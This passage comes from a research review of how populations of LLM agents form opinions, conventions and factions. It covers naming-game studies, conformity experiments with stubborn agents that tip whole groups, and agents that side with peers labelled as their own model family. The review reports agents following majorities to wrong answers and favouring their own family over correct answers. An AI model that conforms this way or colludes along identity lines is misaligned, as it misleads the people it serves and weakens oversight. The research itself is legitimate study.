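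They also tried two stronger pressures on populations that started with a disagreement. In one, each agent heard only the peer it found most compelling. In the other, agents gave much more weight to arguments that supported their existing view. Neither pressure polarized any of the populations. The GPT-4.1 agents kept a wide spread of views, but it did not grow. *Redundancy Is Not Independence* (2026) summarizes earlier work with a similar result, in which networks of LLM agents reached a consensus that matched the scientific evidence and fragmented only after the researchers induced confirmation bias.

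Of these experiments, the one with a neutral start comes closest to a population of true copies. Under Caticha and colleagues' learning rule, tiny disagreements on one evenly balanced issue can grow if the agents begin with no trust in each other, but even slight initial trust prevents this. Random variation between agents must have produced some tiny disagreements in the neutral-start experiment, but they did not grow. Either the agents trusted each other a little from the start, or these models do not follow the part of the rule that pushes agents apart.

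The experiment covered only two policy issues, both economic, and most conditions had only three to five runs. The general pattern did hold in the five models that the researchers reran with twice as many agents and rounds. The questionnaire places each agent on one axis, so it cannot show how an agent would trade one value against another. Because the silent agents wrote no statements, some of the apparent peer influence could come from having to argue a position in writing.

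### Predicting the outcome of a debate

If starting positions matter this much, we should be able to predict how a debate ends from how it begins. In *Physics of Agents*, El, Paeng and colleagues (2026) tried this with a model that physicists use for magnets. They simulated 9,600 populations of 32 agents for eight rounds, running each population on one of four small models, such as GPT-4o mini. The agents discussed political statements or maths problems with two possible answers. For the political statements, each agent had a persona based on a real person's survey answers. In most of the networks, each agent received messages grouped by whether it tended to agree or disagree with the source.

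Each agent voted five times per round. The average of its votes, from −1 to 1, was its opinion, which measured both its side and how firmly it held its view. El and colleagues used two order parameters to distinguish three collective states. Net opinion is the average of all agents' opinions, and conviction is the average of the squared opinions. If half the agents are at 1 and half at −1, net opinion is 0 and conviction is 1, which is polarization. If half are at 0.2 and half at −0.2, net opinion is again 0 but conviction is only 0.04, which is indifference. In consensus, conviction and the absolute value of net opinion are both high.

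Most populations started out indifferent and became more convinced as they talked, and consensus grew steadily more common. The study can't be used to estimate how common polarization was, because El and colleagues set the thresholds for each model so that indifference, consensus and polarization occurred about equally often overall. For Gemma on maths problems, a population with 31 agents firmly on one side and a single firm dissenter counted as polarized.

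Their model predicts each agent's next answer from the current answers of its contacts. In a form equivalent to theirs, with answers $s_j$ of +1 or −1, the chance that agent $i$ next answers +1 is

$$P(s_i = +1) = \sigma\Big(a\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{friendly}} s_j + b\sum_{j\,\in\,\text{unfriendly}} s_j + g_i\Big).$$

Here $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability, $g_i$ is the agent's own leaning on the question, and $a$ and $b$ are the weights given to friendly and unfriendly contacts. A positive weight makes the agent more likely to give the same answer as a contact, and a negative weight makes it less likely.

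The fitted weights help explain why agents usually moved towards consensus. Friendly contacts had weights between 0.99 and 3.03. Unfriendly contacts had weights of at most 0.73, but these were positive in six of eight combinations of model and question type, so agents usually moved slightly towards sources they supposedly disagreed with. Clear repulsion appeared only in GPT-4o mini on political statements, with a weight of −0.47. El and colleagues conclude that hostile ties were too weak to keep two camps apart, though strong opposing leanings ($g_i$) could still do so, which fits the committed personas in the subsidy debate.

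These weights also bear on whether a model moves away from an agent it has disagreed with or just pays it less attention, which the tests by Caticha and colleagues left open. In El and colleagues' populations, an unfriendly tie mostly weakened a contact's influence without reversing it. A contact that "tends to disagree with you" gives a model much less reason to believe the opposite of what it says than one with a record of wrong answers, as in the archive test.

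The model scored 75–86% when predicting a single step, on a measure where always repeating the current answer earns 50%. When it received only the starting answers and had to simulate all eight rounds, it scored 61–77%. It reproduced the overall mix of outcomes to within about 3 percentage points on maths and 5 on politics. It was much worse at predicting how a particular population would end, and there is a limit to how well any model could do this, because four runs with identical personas, contacts and questions often ended differently.

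El and colleagues kept only the questions on which the agents' initial answers varied most, because interaction could have changed little on the others. Copies that discuss ordinary questions would probably agree from the first round more often than these populations did.

### What preserves a division in other experiments

Results differ partly because some prompts fix an agent's position more firmly than others. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had five copies of one model spend 20 rounds discussing the character of someone called Noah. The agents knew nothing about Noah, and each received a stance, from strongly negative to strongly positive, only for its opening message. With five different models, He and colleagues estimated that agents kept just 2–18% of their weight on their starting view. The prompt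 also told them to combine others' messages with their own earlier opinions, which is nearly an instruction to average. By contrast, the committed personas in the subsidy debate had a lasting identity and a reason for their view, and some never gave up that view.

Contact between the camps also affects opinions, but less uniformly than the classical models suggest. In Cau and colleagues' experiment on the ship with replaced parts, 100 agents started at the two ends of the opinion scale. The researchers varied how often agents were connected to their own side, from never to always. In balanced populations running on a small Llama model, agents moved towards agreeing with the statement, but more slowly when most of their contacts shared their view. Populations running on a small Gemma model stayed split 50–50 even when every contact was with the other side.

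Part of that stability may come from the scoring. An agent that rejects an argument should move away from its opponent, but an agent already at the end of the scale cannot move any further. Agents at the ends of the scale therefore get the same scores whether they reject every argument or ignore them all.

Peer pressure changed Gemma's behaviour. When agents were also told how opinions were distributed among their neighbours, Gemma agents with many neighbours on the other side began to shift their opinions. Agents that opposed the statement moved towards their opponent's position almost every time if most of their neighbours sided with the opponent. Cau and colleagues cite earlier work by Mehdizadeh and Hilbert, who found that the amount of peer pressure an agent needs before it changes its mind differs between models.

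The larger camp did not always win. In one set of runs, only 10 of the 100 agents agreed with the statement at first. Once Llama agents could see their neighbours' opinions, agreement became the most common view at every level of contact between the camps except complete separation. With Gemma, the minority grew substantially only when all of each agent's contacts were in the opposing camp. In that network, an agent in the majority sees only minority opinions, so conforming to its neighbours means leaving the majority. Cau and colleagues tested one topic, with one network for each level of contact, so the levels at which the outcome changed may not hold elsewhere.

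Personality can also keep a population divided, at least in some models. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?*, ran 991 simulations of a small social network, mostly with 100 agents and 30 rounds. All agents in a simulation ran on the same model, and prompts gave them different levels of five personality traits. In the main model, Llama 3.1 8B, agreeable populations converged, while neurotic ones (prone to anxiety and negative emotion) stayed split into two camps. The variance of opinions on gun control, scored from −3 to 3, averaged 1.34 in ordinary populations, 0.30 in agreeable ones and 2.71 in neurotic ones. One typical neurotic population ended up split 51 to 49.

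The neurotic populations' opinions moved apart on five of six topics during the run, but this may not contradict the finding that discussion does not create division. Bin Tareaf did not run a control without discussion, and GPT-4.1 agents in the subsidy debate moved apart without any discussion, so the personas alone may have caused the division. The network's feed, which favoured posts from agents with similar opinions, does not seem to be the cause. When Bin Tareaf removed this preference, 33 of 36 measured effects kept their direction.

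Agreeable populations were less harmonious than their low variance suggests. Only 25 of their 598 replies were between a supporter and an opponent, compared with 72 of 435 in ordinary populations. Agreeable populations still had many pairs of agents with opposing views, but those agents rarely replied to each other.

Populations whose members had nearly the same, average personality were the most like a set of copies. In the main model, their opinion variance was about 0.5, compared with 1.3 in ordinary populations. Populations with more varied personalities had more varied opinions, but also more replies between opposing sides. This pattern held in Qwen2.5 14B but not in Qwen2.5 7B. The effects of single traits were even less consistent across models, so a personality prompt's effect on one model is a poor guide to its effect on another. In Qwen2.5 7B, for example, high neuroticism reduced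 opinion variance by 1.78 instead of raising it.

### Agreement that leans one way

Populations that converge don't necessarily settle midway between their starting positions. In El and colleagues' political debates, the share of populations leaning right rose from 75% to 96% for Gemma, from 52% to 67% for Qwen and from 30% to 37% for GPT-4o mini. For Llama it stayed near 53%. The Llama agents in Cau and colleagues' experiment moved towards agreeing with the statement. Gemini agents in the subsidy debate moved towards a shared point at −0.29, mildly against subsidies.

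Some of this drift reflects a habit of answering rather than an opinion. On El and colleagues' maths problems, +1 was correct as often as −1, yet the share of Llama populations favouring +1 fell from 39% to 16% over eight rounds. They balanced the political statements so that such a habit would cancel out, but the drift to the right remained.

A tendency that is weak in individual agents can determine what a whole population agrees on, and populations running on different models could settle on opposite positions.

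## Identical populations that settle on different conventions

Populations of agents with the same model and prompt can also settle on different positions, even when all the agents within each population agree. Most of the evidence concerns conventions, which are choices, such as driving on the left, that agents share because others make them rather than because those choices are better.

### How a convention arises

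Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, had populations of 24 LLM agents play the naming game, a standard model of how people come to share words. In each interaction, two randomly chosen agents each pick a name from a list of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the names match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent's prompt contains its last five interactions, with both players' choices, the result and the points. The prompt doesn't mention a wider population, and agents gain points only by matching their current partner.

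Two agents that choose names at random from ten letters match a tenth of the time, so most early interactions fail. In a simpler version with two names, Llama 3.1 70B kept its name after a first success 99.4% of the time and switched after a first failure 97.3% of the time. When one name becomes more common by chance, agents using it therefore match more often and tend to keep it. Populations of Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents all agreed on one letter within 15 rounds, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Populations of 200 agents also reached agreement, as did populations choosing from all 26 letters.

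### A bias that no single agent has

The winning letter varied from run to run, but some letters won much more often than others. Individual preferences explain part of this. When the list included A, agents overwhelmingly chose it first and their populations always settled on it. On a list of ten letters without A, populations of Llama 2 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still favoured particular letters, even though individual agents had no significant preference in their first choice.

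Ashery and colleagues traced the origin of such a bias in Llama 3.1 agents choosing between Q and M. The agents picked M 50.8% of the time in their first interaction and 48.7% in their second, neither significantly different from half. In their third interaction, they picked M 56.3% of the time.

The bias comes from how the model responds to mixed histories. An agent that had played M and met Q, then played Q and met M, chose M 85% of the time. An agent with the same history but with Q and M swapped chose Q only 45% of the time. These figures would be equal if the model treated the two letters alike. Later interactions amplify the difference, because agents meet M more often and so succeed with it more often. Testing a single agent without a history cannot reveal this bias.

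### How many committed agents overturn a convention

A population that has agreed on a name normally keeps it. Ashery and colleagues tested how stable this agreement is by adding committed agents, which use the other name in every interaction. The population ends up using both names if the share of committed agents is below a critical level, and everyone adopts the committed agents' name if it is above that level. The critical share is 10–40% in theoretical models, and experiments with people support a figure of about 25%.

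The range for LLMs was much wider. In one case, a single committed agent out of 48 (2%) was enough in a Llama 3 population, while Llama 2 needed up to 67%. Llama 3.1 populations that began with the less favoured name needed no committed agents, because they switched to the favoured one anyway. Overturning a favoured name generally took more committed agents than overturning its rival.

These figures are not directly comparable across models because the Llama 3 agents remembered only three interactions and played in populations of 48, while the others remembered five and played in populations of 24. A shorter memory probably makes an agent easier to convert, since it forgets its past successes sooner. Still, the thresholds differ so much that the 25% figure for people is a poor guide for LLM agents.

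### How group size changes the outcome

In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) used the same game to study how the number of agents affects the result. They limited the choice to two words and tested 11 pairs with a social meaning, such as "her" and "his". Running thousands of live agents would have been too expensive, so they measured how likely each model was to choose each word in every possible memory state. With five remembered interactions and two words, there are 1,365 such states. Simulated agents then drew their choices from these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of live agents.

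GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African" started out neutral, but larger populations settled on "African" more often. The table also gives the chance that two separate populations of the same size settle on different words, which is $2p(1-p)$ if each settles on "African" with probability $p$.

| Agents in each population | Chance of settling on "African" | Chance that two populations differ |
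|---|---|---|
| 3 | 59.9% | 48% |
| 10 | 72.0% | 40% |
| 100 | 98.1% | 4% |
| 1,000 | about 100% | about 0% |

In a small population, the first few choices largely decide the outcome. One word gets ahead by luck, soon fills most agents' memories, and wins within a few rounds. In a large population, hundreds of early choices average out, so neither word gets a decisive lead. Agents then hold mixed memories for longer, and any slight bias in how the model responds to them pushes every run toward the same word.

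A model can favour one word in its first choices and another when responding to mixed memories. Llama 3.1 agents initially preferred "straight" to "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". If one company ran four of these agents and another ran 24, the two populations would more often than not settle on different words, despite using the same model, prompt and task.

To explain why large populations become predictable, Flint and colleagues derived an equation for an infinitely large population. Let $x_k$ be the share of agents in memory state $k$, and let $P_k(i,j)$ be the probability that an agent in state $i$ moves to state $k$ after meeting one in state $j$. Then

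$$\frac{dx_k}{dt} = -x_k + \sum_i\sum_j x_i x_j P_k(i,j).$$

The first term counts agents leaving state $k$ and the second counts agents entering it. The equation contains no randomness, so the starting shares determine the outcome. For most combinations of model and word pair, agreement on the favoured word was stable, meaning the population returned to it after a small disturbance. Agreement on the other word was sometimes stable too, but a population that started with empty memories did not reach it.

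The population size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents, when Llama agents chose between "short" and "tall", to about 10,000, when Qwen agents chose between "Black" and "White". A few large Llama populations never agreed. When the options were "less" and "more", for example, agreement on either word was unstable, so both stayed in use.

Adding more agents therefore makes separate populations of one model more alike when they start from the same state. It can also make populations of different models differ reliably. Qwen and Phi populations settled on "her", while GPT-4o and Llama populations settled on "his", although the individual agents had nearly the same initial preferences.

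The researchers chose word pairs known to provoke bias, so ordinary choices may show weaker effects. The game also measures which word agents coordinate on, not how they would treat the people that word describes.

### When chance picks the winner

Even when agents have no preference among conventions, a large population still has to settle on one. In *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?*, Tanaka (2026) uses the term "memetic drift" for the process that decides the winner in this case, after genetic drift, in which a gene variant spreads through a population by luck.

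In Tanaka's model, each of $N$ agents holds a belief $x_i$, a list of probabilities for $K$ possible labels. At each step a random speaker draws a label from its belief and says it to a random listener, whose belief moves part of the way towards that label:

$$x_L' = (1-\alpha)\,x_L + \alpha\,y.$$

Here $y$ is the message and $\alpha$ is the share of the listener's belief that one message replaces. If speakers could send their whole belief instead of one label, this update would be DeGroot's averaging, and a population that started undecided would stay undecided. Drawing the label at random breaks the tie, because the listener treats the speaker's arbitrary choice as evidence.

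For example, suppose that agents A, B and C are each undecided between the labels "dax" and "wug", and that listeners fully adopt whatever they hear ($\alpha$ = 1). A speaks to B, B to C, and C to A. If A happens to say "dax", B adopts it and says it to C, who says it back to A, so everyone uses "dax" after three messages. In a second population with the same agents and the same order of speakers, everyone ends up using "wug" if A happens to say "wug" first, so the two populations settle on different labels because of one random choice.

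With $\alpha$ = 0.5, the first draw matters less. B's belief in "dax" rises to 0.75, so B has a 75% chance of repeating the label. If B and C both repeat it, the average belief in "dax" is 0.75 after three messages. Further messages don't change this average in expectation, so the population has a 75% chance of settling on "dax" and a 25% chance of settling on "wug".

To track agreement, Tanaka uses an order parameter $U$, the sum of the squared entries of the population's average belief. It equals $1/K$ when everyone is undecided and 1 when everyone is sure of the same label. If agents' beliefs stay similar to each other, the gap between $U$ and 1 shrinks on average as

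$$1-U = \frac{K-1}{K}\,e^{-(\alpha/N)^2\,t/m},$$

where $t$ counts messages and $m$ is the number of labels a speaker draws for each message. One message can shift the population's average belief by at most about $\alpha/N$, and random shifts add up through their squares, which is why $N^2$ appears. Four times as many agents need 16 times as many messages, or four times as many per agent. Drawing more labels per message also slows drift, because it gives the listener a more accurate picture of the speaker's belief.

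The model has no separate term for memory length. If an agent gave equal weight to its last $H$ messages, each new one would replace about $1/H$ of its belief, so $\alpha$ would be roughly $1/H$. Doubling the memory would then slow drift by a factor of about four. Nobody has tested this inference, because Tanaka's LLM agents always remembered ten messages.

Tanaka compared the model with populations of $N$ = 2 to 32 agents running on GPT-4o or Claude Haiku 4.5. The agents chose among three made-up labels, with no points to win and no correct answer. For both LLMs, early drift fell roughly as $1/N^2$, and the number of messages needed for consensus rose roughly as $N^2$. One fitted value of $\alpha$ per LLM described populations of every size tested. In a separate test with four GPT-4o agents, early drift slowed as predicted when each message contained two, three or four labels. Across runs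 with 24 GPT-4o agents, each of the three labels won at least once.

The timing results are less certain for larger populations. Each combination of model and size had only five runs, which stopped after an average of 30 interactions per agent. The reported times include only runs that reached consensus by then, so they may leave out the slowest runs.

When the labels are equally attractive, two separate populations settle on different ones with probability $1-1/K$. This is two thirds with three labels and 90% with ten. A slight preference changes the odds. With two labels and a preference of strength $h$ for the first, the chance that it wins is approximately

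$$P(\text{first label wins}) \approx \frac{1}{1+e^{-\Gamma}}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{mNh}{\alpha}.$$

If an undecided speaker says the first label 50.5% of the time ($h$ = 0.02), with $\alpha$ = 0.2 and $m$ = 1, a population of ten agents settles on that label about 73% of the time. Two such populations therefore settle on different labels in about 39% of cases. Two populations of 100 agents do so in fewer than 1 in 10,000 cases. Tanaka found the same pattern when GPT-4o agents chose between "Dog" and "Cat". The winner varied among populations of eight but was always "Cat" in populations of 800.

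### Conformity in groups of up to 1,000 agents

Agents in the naming game see one partner at a time, while agents on a shared platform may see everyone. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) showed each agent a list of all the other agents' choices between two meaningless labels, then asked which label it wanted to support. The agents had no memory and did not see their own previous choice. The prompt offered no reward and contained no instruction to agree.

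In nine of the ten models, one formula described the response. Let $m$ now stand for the lead of the first label, from −1 if nobody supports it to 1 if everybody does. An agent chooses that label with probability

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big[1+\tanh(\beta m)\big].$$

De Marzo and colleagues call $\beta$ the majority force. At $\beta$ = 0, agents ignore the others and choose at random. At $\beta$ = 2, an agent picks the leading label 88% of the time when three quarters of the agents support it. The same formula describes how atoms in a magnet align.

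The formula also explains why large groups can fail to agree. An agent facing a unanimous group still chooses the other label with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, which is 1.8% at $\beta$ = 2. At that rate, on average fewer than one agent in a group of 50 would choose the other label at any time, but about 18 would in a group of 1,000. Full agreement in a group of $N$ agents therefore requires $\beta$ to exceed roughly $\tfrac12\ln N$. The largest group that could reliably agree had about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents still agreed at 1,000, the largest size tested.

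In another simulation, 150 Llama agents ended up in groups small enough to agree, including one of 25. The simulation's rules placed agents that still disagreed after ten rounds in different groups, so the agents did not choose to form factions.

Larger groups found it harder to agree in this experiment, but in the naming game their choice of convention was more predictable. Flint and colleagues attribute the difference to what agents see. In the naming game, each agent sees only its own few meetings, while the list shows the state of the whole group. The first result is also about whether a group agrees, and the second is about what it agrees on.

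Öz (2026), in *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, points out that the experiment left out correct answers, unequal information and consequences, among other things. Following the majority is a reasonable way to choose a label when agents have nothing else to go on. It is more worrying if they follow the majority when they have a reason not to.

### Majorities that outweigh a model's own view

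De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, repeated the experiment with nine newer models and 100 pairs of opposing opinions, mostly political. They added a bias $h$ for the model's own leaning:

$$P(m) = \tfrac12\big[1+\tanh(\beta(m+h))\big].$$

Populations of 50 Gemma 3 27B agents chose between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When support started out even, they always moved towards self-identification. When 45 of the 50 agents started with biological sex classification, nearly every population settled on it, even though the model, prompt and question were the same. When the choice was between "renewable energy" and "fossil fuels", Gemma populations ended on renewable energy whatever the starting split.

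Whether a population can get stuck on the side its model disfavours depends on both numbers. According to the theory, this can happen if $\beta$ is above 1 and

$$|h| < \sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\text{artanh}\sqrt{1-\tfrac{1}{\beta}}.$$

At $\beta$ = 2, the limit is about 0.27. An agent with that bias picks its favoured opinion 74% of the time when the others are evenly split, yet a population of such agents can remain almost unanimous on the opposite opinion. At $\beta$ = 3, this can happen even when agents pick their favoured opinion up to 93% of the time in an even split. The bias was within the limit for more than 60% of the opinion pairs with Gemma 3 27B, about 60% with a Gemini 2.5 model and 30% with GPT-5 mini. Simulations that started with 95% of agents holding the disfavoured opinion confirmed the limit. Populations with a bias within it kept that opinion, while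 those with a larger bias returned to the favoured one.

A temporary disturbance can have a permanent effect. When De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn agents to 50 ordinary Gemma agents, the ordinary agents switched to the position "biological sex classification" and kept it after the stubborn agents left. On renewable energy, even 225 stubborn agents had no lasting effect. For an unbiased population with $\beta$ = 2, the theory predicts a tipping point of about 19 stubborn agents for every 100 ordinary ones, though in some cases fewer than 10% were enough.

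The agents in these populations remember nothing, but each population's current state still reflects its past. Two populations with identical members can hold opposite positions because different agents passed through them months earlier, and inspecting the members one by one would reveal no difference.

Dolan (2026), in *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, calls a population "misaligned" if it holds the opposite of what the same agents would choose from an even start, whether or not that choice is good. The experiment therefore supports a narrower claim than Dolan's description of the result as models adopting unsafe values. The setup also favours conformity, since agents see a list of opinions but no arguments, and don't know what they said before. The researchers turned off reasoning before answering, or set it to the minimum, in models capable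 of it. In the policy debates among copies of one model, by contrast, agents had personas and reasons, and some kept their positions when half the group disagreed.

Agents can also follow a majority to a wrong answer. Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia studied this social pressure in *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (2026). Dolan reports that models that did very well on a simple visual test on their own began giving wrong answers when they faced a group, much as people did in the psychologist Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s.

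Larger majorities don't increase conformity as consistently as the formula suggests. In one test in *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), Llama 3 70B conformed 33% of the time when three peers agreed and 70% when six did. In another, Qwen2 72B conformed less with six peers than with five. *A Quantitative Approach to Asch Conformity in Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that all the frontier models it tested conformed, but that ten peers often had no more influence than five. The models readily adopted answers close to their own but almost never distant ones. A group could therefore move a model far from its original answer only through a series of small steps that each look plausible.

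### Less disagreement inside, more difference between

Conformity has opposite effects within and between populations. Suppose two populations of 24 agents each are undecided between two equally attractive labels. Initially, about half the agents in each population use the first label, and the two shares typically differ by around 10 percentage points. Any two agents disagree half the time, whether or not they belong to the same population.

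After both populations have converged, members of the same population never disagree. The populations' shares differ by either 0 or 100 percentage points, with equal probability, so agents from different populations either never disagree or always do. Averaged over many such pairs of populations, they still disagree half the time, as they did at the start.

Identical populations are less likely to settle on different conventions when their agents share a preference for one of them, and in large populations of one model such a preference can rule this out. Populations can still diverge if their sizes, models or histories differ. Histories may matter most in practice, because deployed agents rarely start from an even split or an empty memory. They inherit notes, code and habits from earlier agents, and conformity can preserve whatever position those agents happened to favour.

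### When two such groups meet

None of these experiments merged two populations that had already settled on different conventions, but some of the results suggest what might happen. In the experiment with opposing opinions, agents have no memory, so merging two unanimous groups is the same as starting a single population with that split. If 25 Gemma agents from each side of the question about gender and sex merged, all 50 should end up supporting self-identification. If five supporters of self-identification joined 45 agents from the other side, the merged population should adopt the larger group's position.

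Agents with memories are harder to predict, because each arrives with a record of success with its own convention. Under Flint and colleagues' equation, if agreement on one word is unstable, even a few users of the other word could start a complete switch. If agreement on either word is stable, the outcome should depend on the groups' relative sizes and on how strongly the model favours one word. The experiments with committed agents probably understate how large an incoming group would have to be to change the convention, since ordinary newcomers can be converted.

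Who interacts with whom could matter as much as how many agents hold each convention. In the naming game, every agent is equally likely to meet every other. If two groups with different conventions joined but still interacted mostly with their own members, each convention would keep producing matches and both might survive, leaving a lasting division within the combined population. Ashery and colleagues and Flint and colleagues both leave structured networks and populations that mix different models to future work.

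Agents may also conform less to a majority of outsiders than to a majority of their own group. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026), which studies how conformity in LLMs depends on identity, cites a 1990 experiment in which people conformed 58% of the time when the majority came from their own group and 8% when it came from another. If LLM agents make a similar distinction, two groups that can tell each other apart may keep their own conventions despite frequent contact.

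## Groups that form around visible labels

Agents can treat outsiders differently only if they can recognize them, and a label in the prompt is the simplest way to make that possible. Among people, even a meaningless label can lead to favouritism. The psychologist Henri Tajfel introduced minimal-group experiments around 1970. In these experiments, researchers assign people to arbitrary groups and ask them to divide resources between two recipients, revealing only each recipient's group. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (2026) explains that people often give more to the recipient from their own group.

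*Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues, 2026) tested whether labels also divide AI agents that have to cooperate. The labels gave the model family each agent ran on, which agents can easily learn in practice from names, system prompts or message headers.

### Electing a leader and excluding a peer

The agents played two games in which a group only has to agree. In Leader Election, every agent votes for a representative each round and may vote for itself. The group succeeds if one candidate gets at least 75% of the votes. In Exclusion, every agent votes to remove another agent, and a removal requires about two thirds of the votes. The group succeeds once few enough agents remain. For example, a group of nine, with three agents from each of three families, has to shrink to three. Groups had 20 rounds, or 30 for Exclusion with 25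 agents.

Each round, every agent sent its vote and a short message to two agents of its choice, and read only the messages addressed to it. Groups of 9, 12 and 25 agents used three, four and five families of open-weight models, respectively. The families were Gemma, GPT-OSS, Nemotron, Qwen and, in the largest groups, GLM. Some groups had equal numbers of agents from each family, while others had more from one. No agent had a persona or a private goal.

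The researchers varied only the information in the prompts. Without labels, the prompts identified agents by number. With true labels, an agent might read that it was "a Gpt agent" and that agent 0 was a Qwen. With shuffled labels, every agent was given the name of a family other than its own. Another version replaced the family names with colours such as teal and coral, which either matched the true families or were shuffled. The researchers ran each combination of game, group size, family balance and labels 50 times.

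### Measuring a faction

For each run, Del Giudice and colleagues built a graph of who adopts whose choice. The link from agent $i$ to agent $j$ has the weight

$$w_{i\to j} = \frac{\text{times } j \text{ received } i\text{'s vote and cast the same vote in the next round}}{\text{times } j \text{ received } i\text{'s vote}}.$$

If agent 1 sends its vote to agent 2 in four rounds, and agent 2 casts that vote in the next round three times, the weight is 0.75.

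One test compares the average weight between agents that share a label with the average between agents that don't. Pairs that never had contact count as zero, so the comparison reflects both whom agents write to and whose votes they repeat. In groups of 12 with equal families and true labels, the average was 1.7 times as high within families as between them in Leader Election, and 3.0 times as high in Exclusion. Without labels, the ratios were 1.2 and 1.0.

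In another test, a standard algorithm searches the graph, without using the labels, for communities, which are sets of agents with strong links to one another. A score called adjusted mutual information then measures how well the communities match the labels. It is near 0 when the match is no better than chance and 1 when the match is exact. For example, if nine agents are split evenly among three labels, and two of the label groups merge into one community while the third stays separate, the usual version of the score is about 0.67. The researchers called a setting factional only if both the ratio and the score passed statistical tests across the 50 runs.

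### Why the label matters more than the model

All 24 settings with true or shuffled family names were factional, and none of the 12 without labels were. The table shows the range of scores across group sizes and family balances.

| Labels in the prompts | Communities compared with | Leader Election | Exclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | True families | 0.02–0.08 | 0.02–0.08 |
| True family names | True families | 0.24–0.53 | 0.55–0.76 |
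| Shuffled family names | Families shown | 0.18–0.35 | 0.55–0.69 |
| Shuffled family names | True families | 0.04–0.18 | 0.03–0.29 |
| Shuffled colours | Colours shown | 0.18–0.31 | 0.72–0.95 |

When every agent carries its true label, Qwen agents might side with each other because they read the word "Qwen" or because they think alike. To tell which, the labels were shuffled, and a Qwen model labelled Gemma tended to vote with the agents labelled Gemma. If similar thinking had caused the camps, it would still have voted with the other Qwen models.

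The true families still met the criterion for factions in two shuffled settings, both with nine agents in families of four, three and two. This happened because the shuffling had to give every agent a false label while keeping the number of each label the same, which is possible only if all members of one family receive the same false label. Shuffled colours avoided this overlap, and their match with the true families was at or below 0.01 in groups of nine.

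The colours also make reputation an unlikely explanation, because an agent has no reason to think that teal agents are more capable than coral ones. Writing style doesn't explain the camps either. Models predicted messages from their own family slightly better, but this advantage stayed with the true families when the labels changed. The probability a model assigned to a peer's vote, just before casting its own, did follow the labels.

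The agents were unlikely to notice that their labels were false. When the researchers asked models which family they belonged to, those without a label named the right one in 35% of answers. Those with a false label repeated it in 78% of answers and named their true family in 11%.

Removing Gemma weakened the camps but didn't eliminate them. In groups of nine with equally sized families and true labels, the score fell from 0.53 to 0.27 in Leader Election and from 0.76 to 0.53 in Exclusion. The result also held when all models used the same sampling settings.

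Agents used the labels openly in their messages. In groups of 12 without labels, no message mentioned a model family. With true labels, about 60% of Leader Election messages and 35% of Exclusion messages did. One Qwen model with the label Gpt switched its vote because "supporting a Qwen representative weakens our collective influence".

Del Giudice and colleagues describe the games as having no stakes, since no agent gains by supporting its own family. But the Leader Election prompt said that the leader would be the agents' only direct channel to humans and would relay humans' orders to them. In Exclusion, the number of survivors equaled the size of the smallest family, so one whole family could survive. Either game could be interpreted as a contest between families. The agents also had little else to distinguish them, so the labels were an obvious thing to coordinate on.

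### Slower decisions and lower success

The researchers added a task in which agents had better information than a label. Groups answered 198 difficult science questions from the GPQA-Diamond benchmark. The agents exchanged answers while electing a leader, and the leader's answer counted as the group's. True labels still produced factions, with scores of 0.28–0.40, compared with 0.00–0.05 without labels. The next table shows how labels affected success and speed in all three tasks.

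| Task | Agents | Success without labels | Success with true labels | Average rounds, without and with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader Election | 9 | 100% | 96% | 6.9 and 9.8 |
| Leader Election | 12 | 99% | 86% | 7.2 and 10.5 |
| Leader Election | 25 | 99% | 84% | 7.9 and 10.9 |
| Exclusion | 9 | 100% | 89% | 12.0 and 13.9 |
| Exclusion | 12 | 83% | 50% | 17.3 and 18.8 |
| Exclusion | 25 | 8% | 0% | 29.9 and 30.0 |
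| Science questions | 9 | 82% | 75% | 8.4 and 11.0 |
| Science questions | 12 | 72% | 64% | 12.6 and 14.5 |

Across the two games, labels lowered average success from 96% to 81%, and groups needed 30% more rounds and generated 55% more tokens. The success figures leave out Exclusion with 25 agents, which was almost impossible even without labels. Including it would give averages of 81% without labels and 67% with them.

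Camps would explain much of the delay. In a group of 12 with three agents per family, a leader needs nine votes, so at least three families must support the same candidate. But the researchers varied the labels, not the camps themselves, so labels may also have slowed groups in other ways, for example by giving agents more to discuss.

One run on a science question shows how a label can affect an answer. A Qwen agent had the correct answer, B, but voted for another Qwen agent that had chosen C, reasoning that Qwen models are usually reliable. It contacted only Qwen agents, received C from both and changed its answer to C. The group later elected the agent that the first agent had voted for and got the question wrong.

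### Trust between agents with arbitrary labels

The agents in those games ran on different models, but labels can also affect trust between copies of one model. *Human-Like In-Group Bias in Instruction-Tuned Language Model Agents* (Lee, 2026) simulated populations of 20 agents, ten labelled Kappa and ten labelled Tilon. In each of 500 turns, one agent met a random partner and chose one of six actions, such as complimenting, cooperating, criticizing or staying neutral. Fixed rules turned these actions into trust scores between 0 and 1, which started at 0.5. For example, a compliment raised each agent's trust in the other by 0.15, while a neutral response changed nothing. Agents saw their own trust scores, so early differences could influence later choices.

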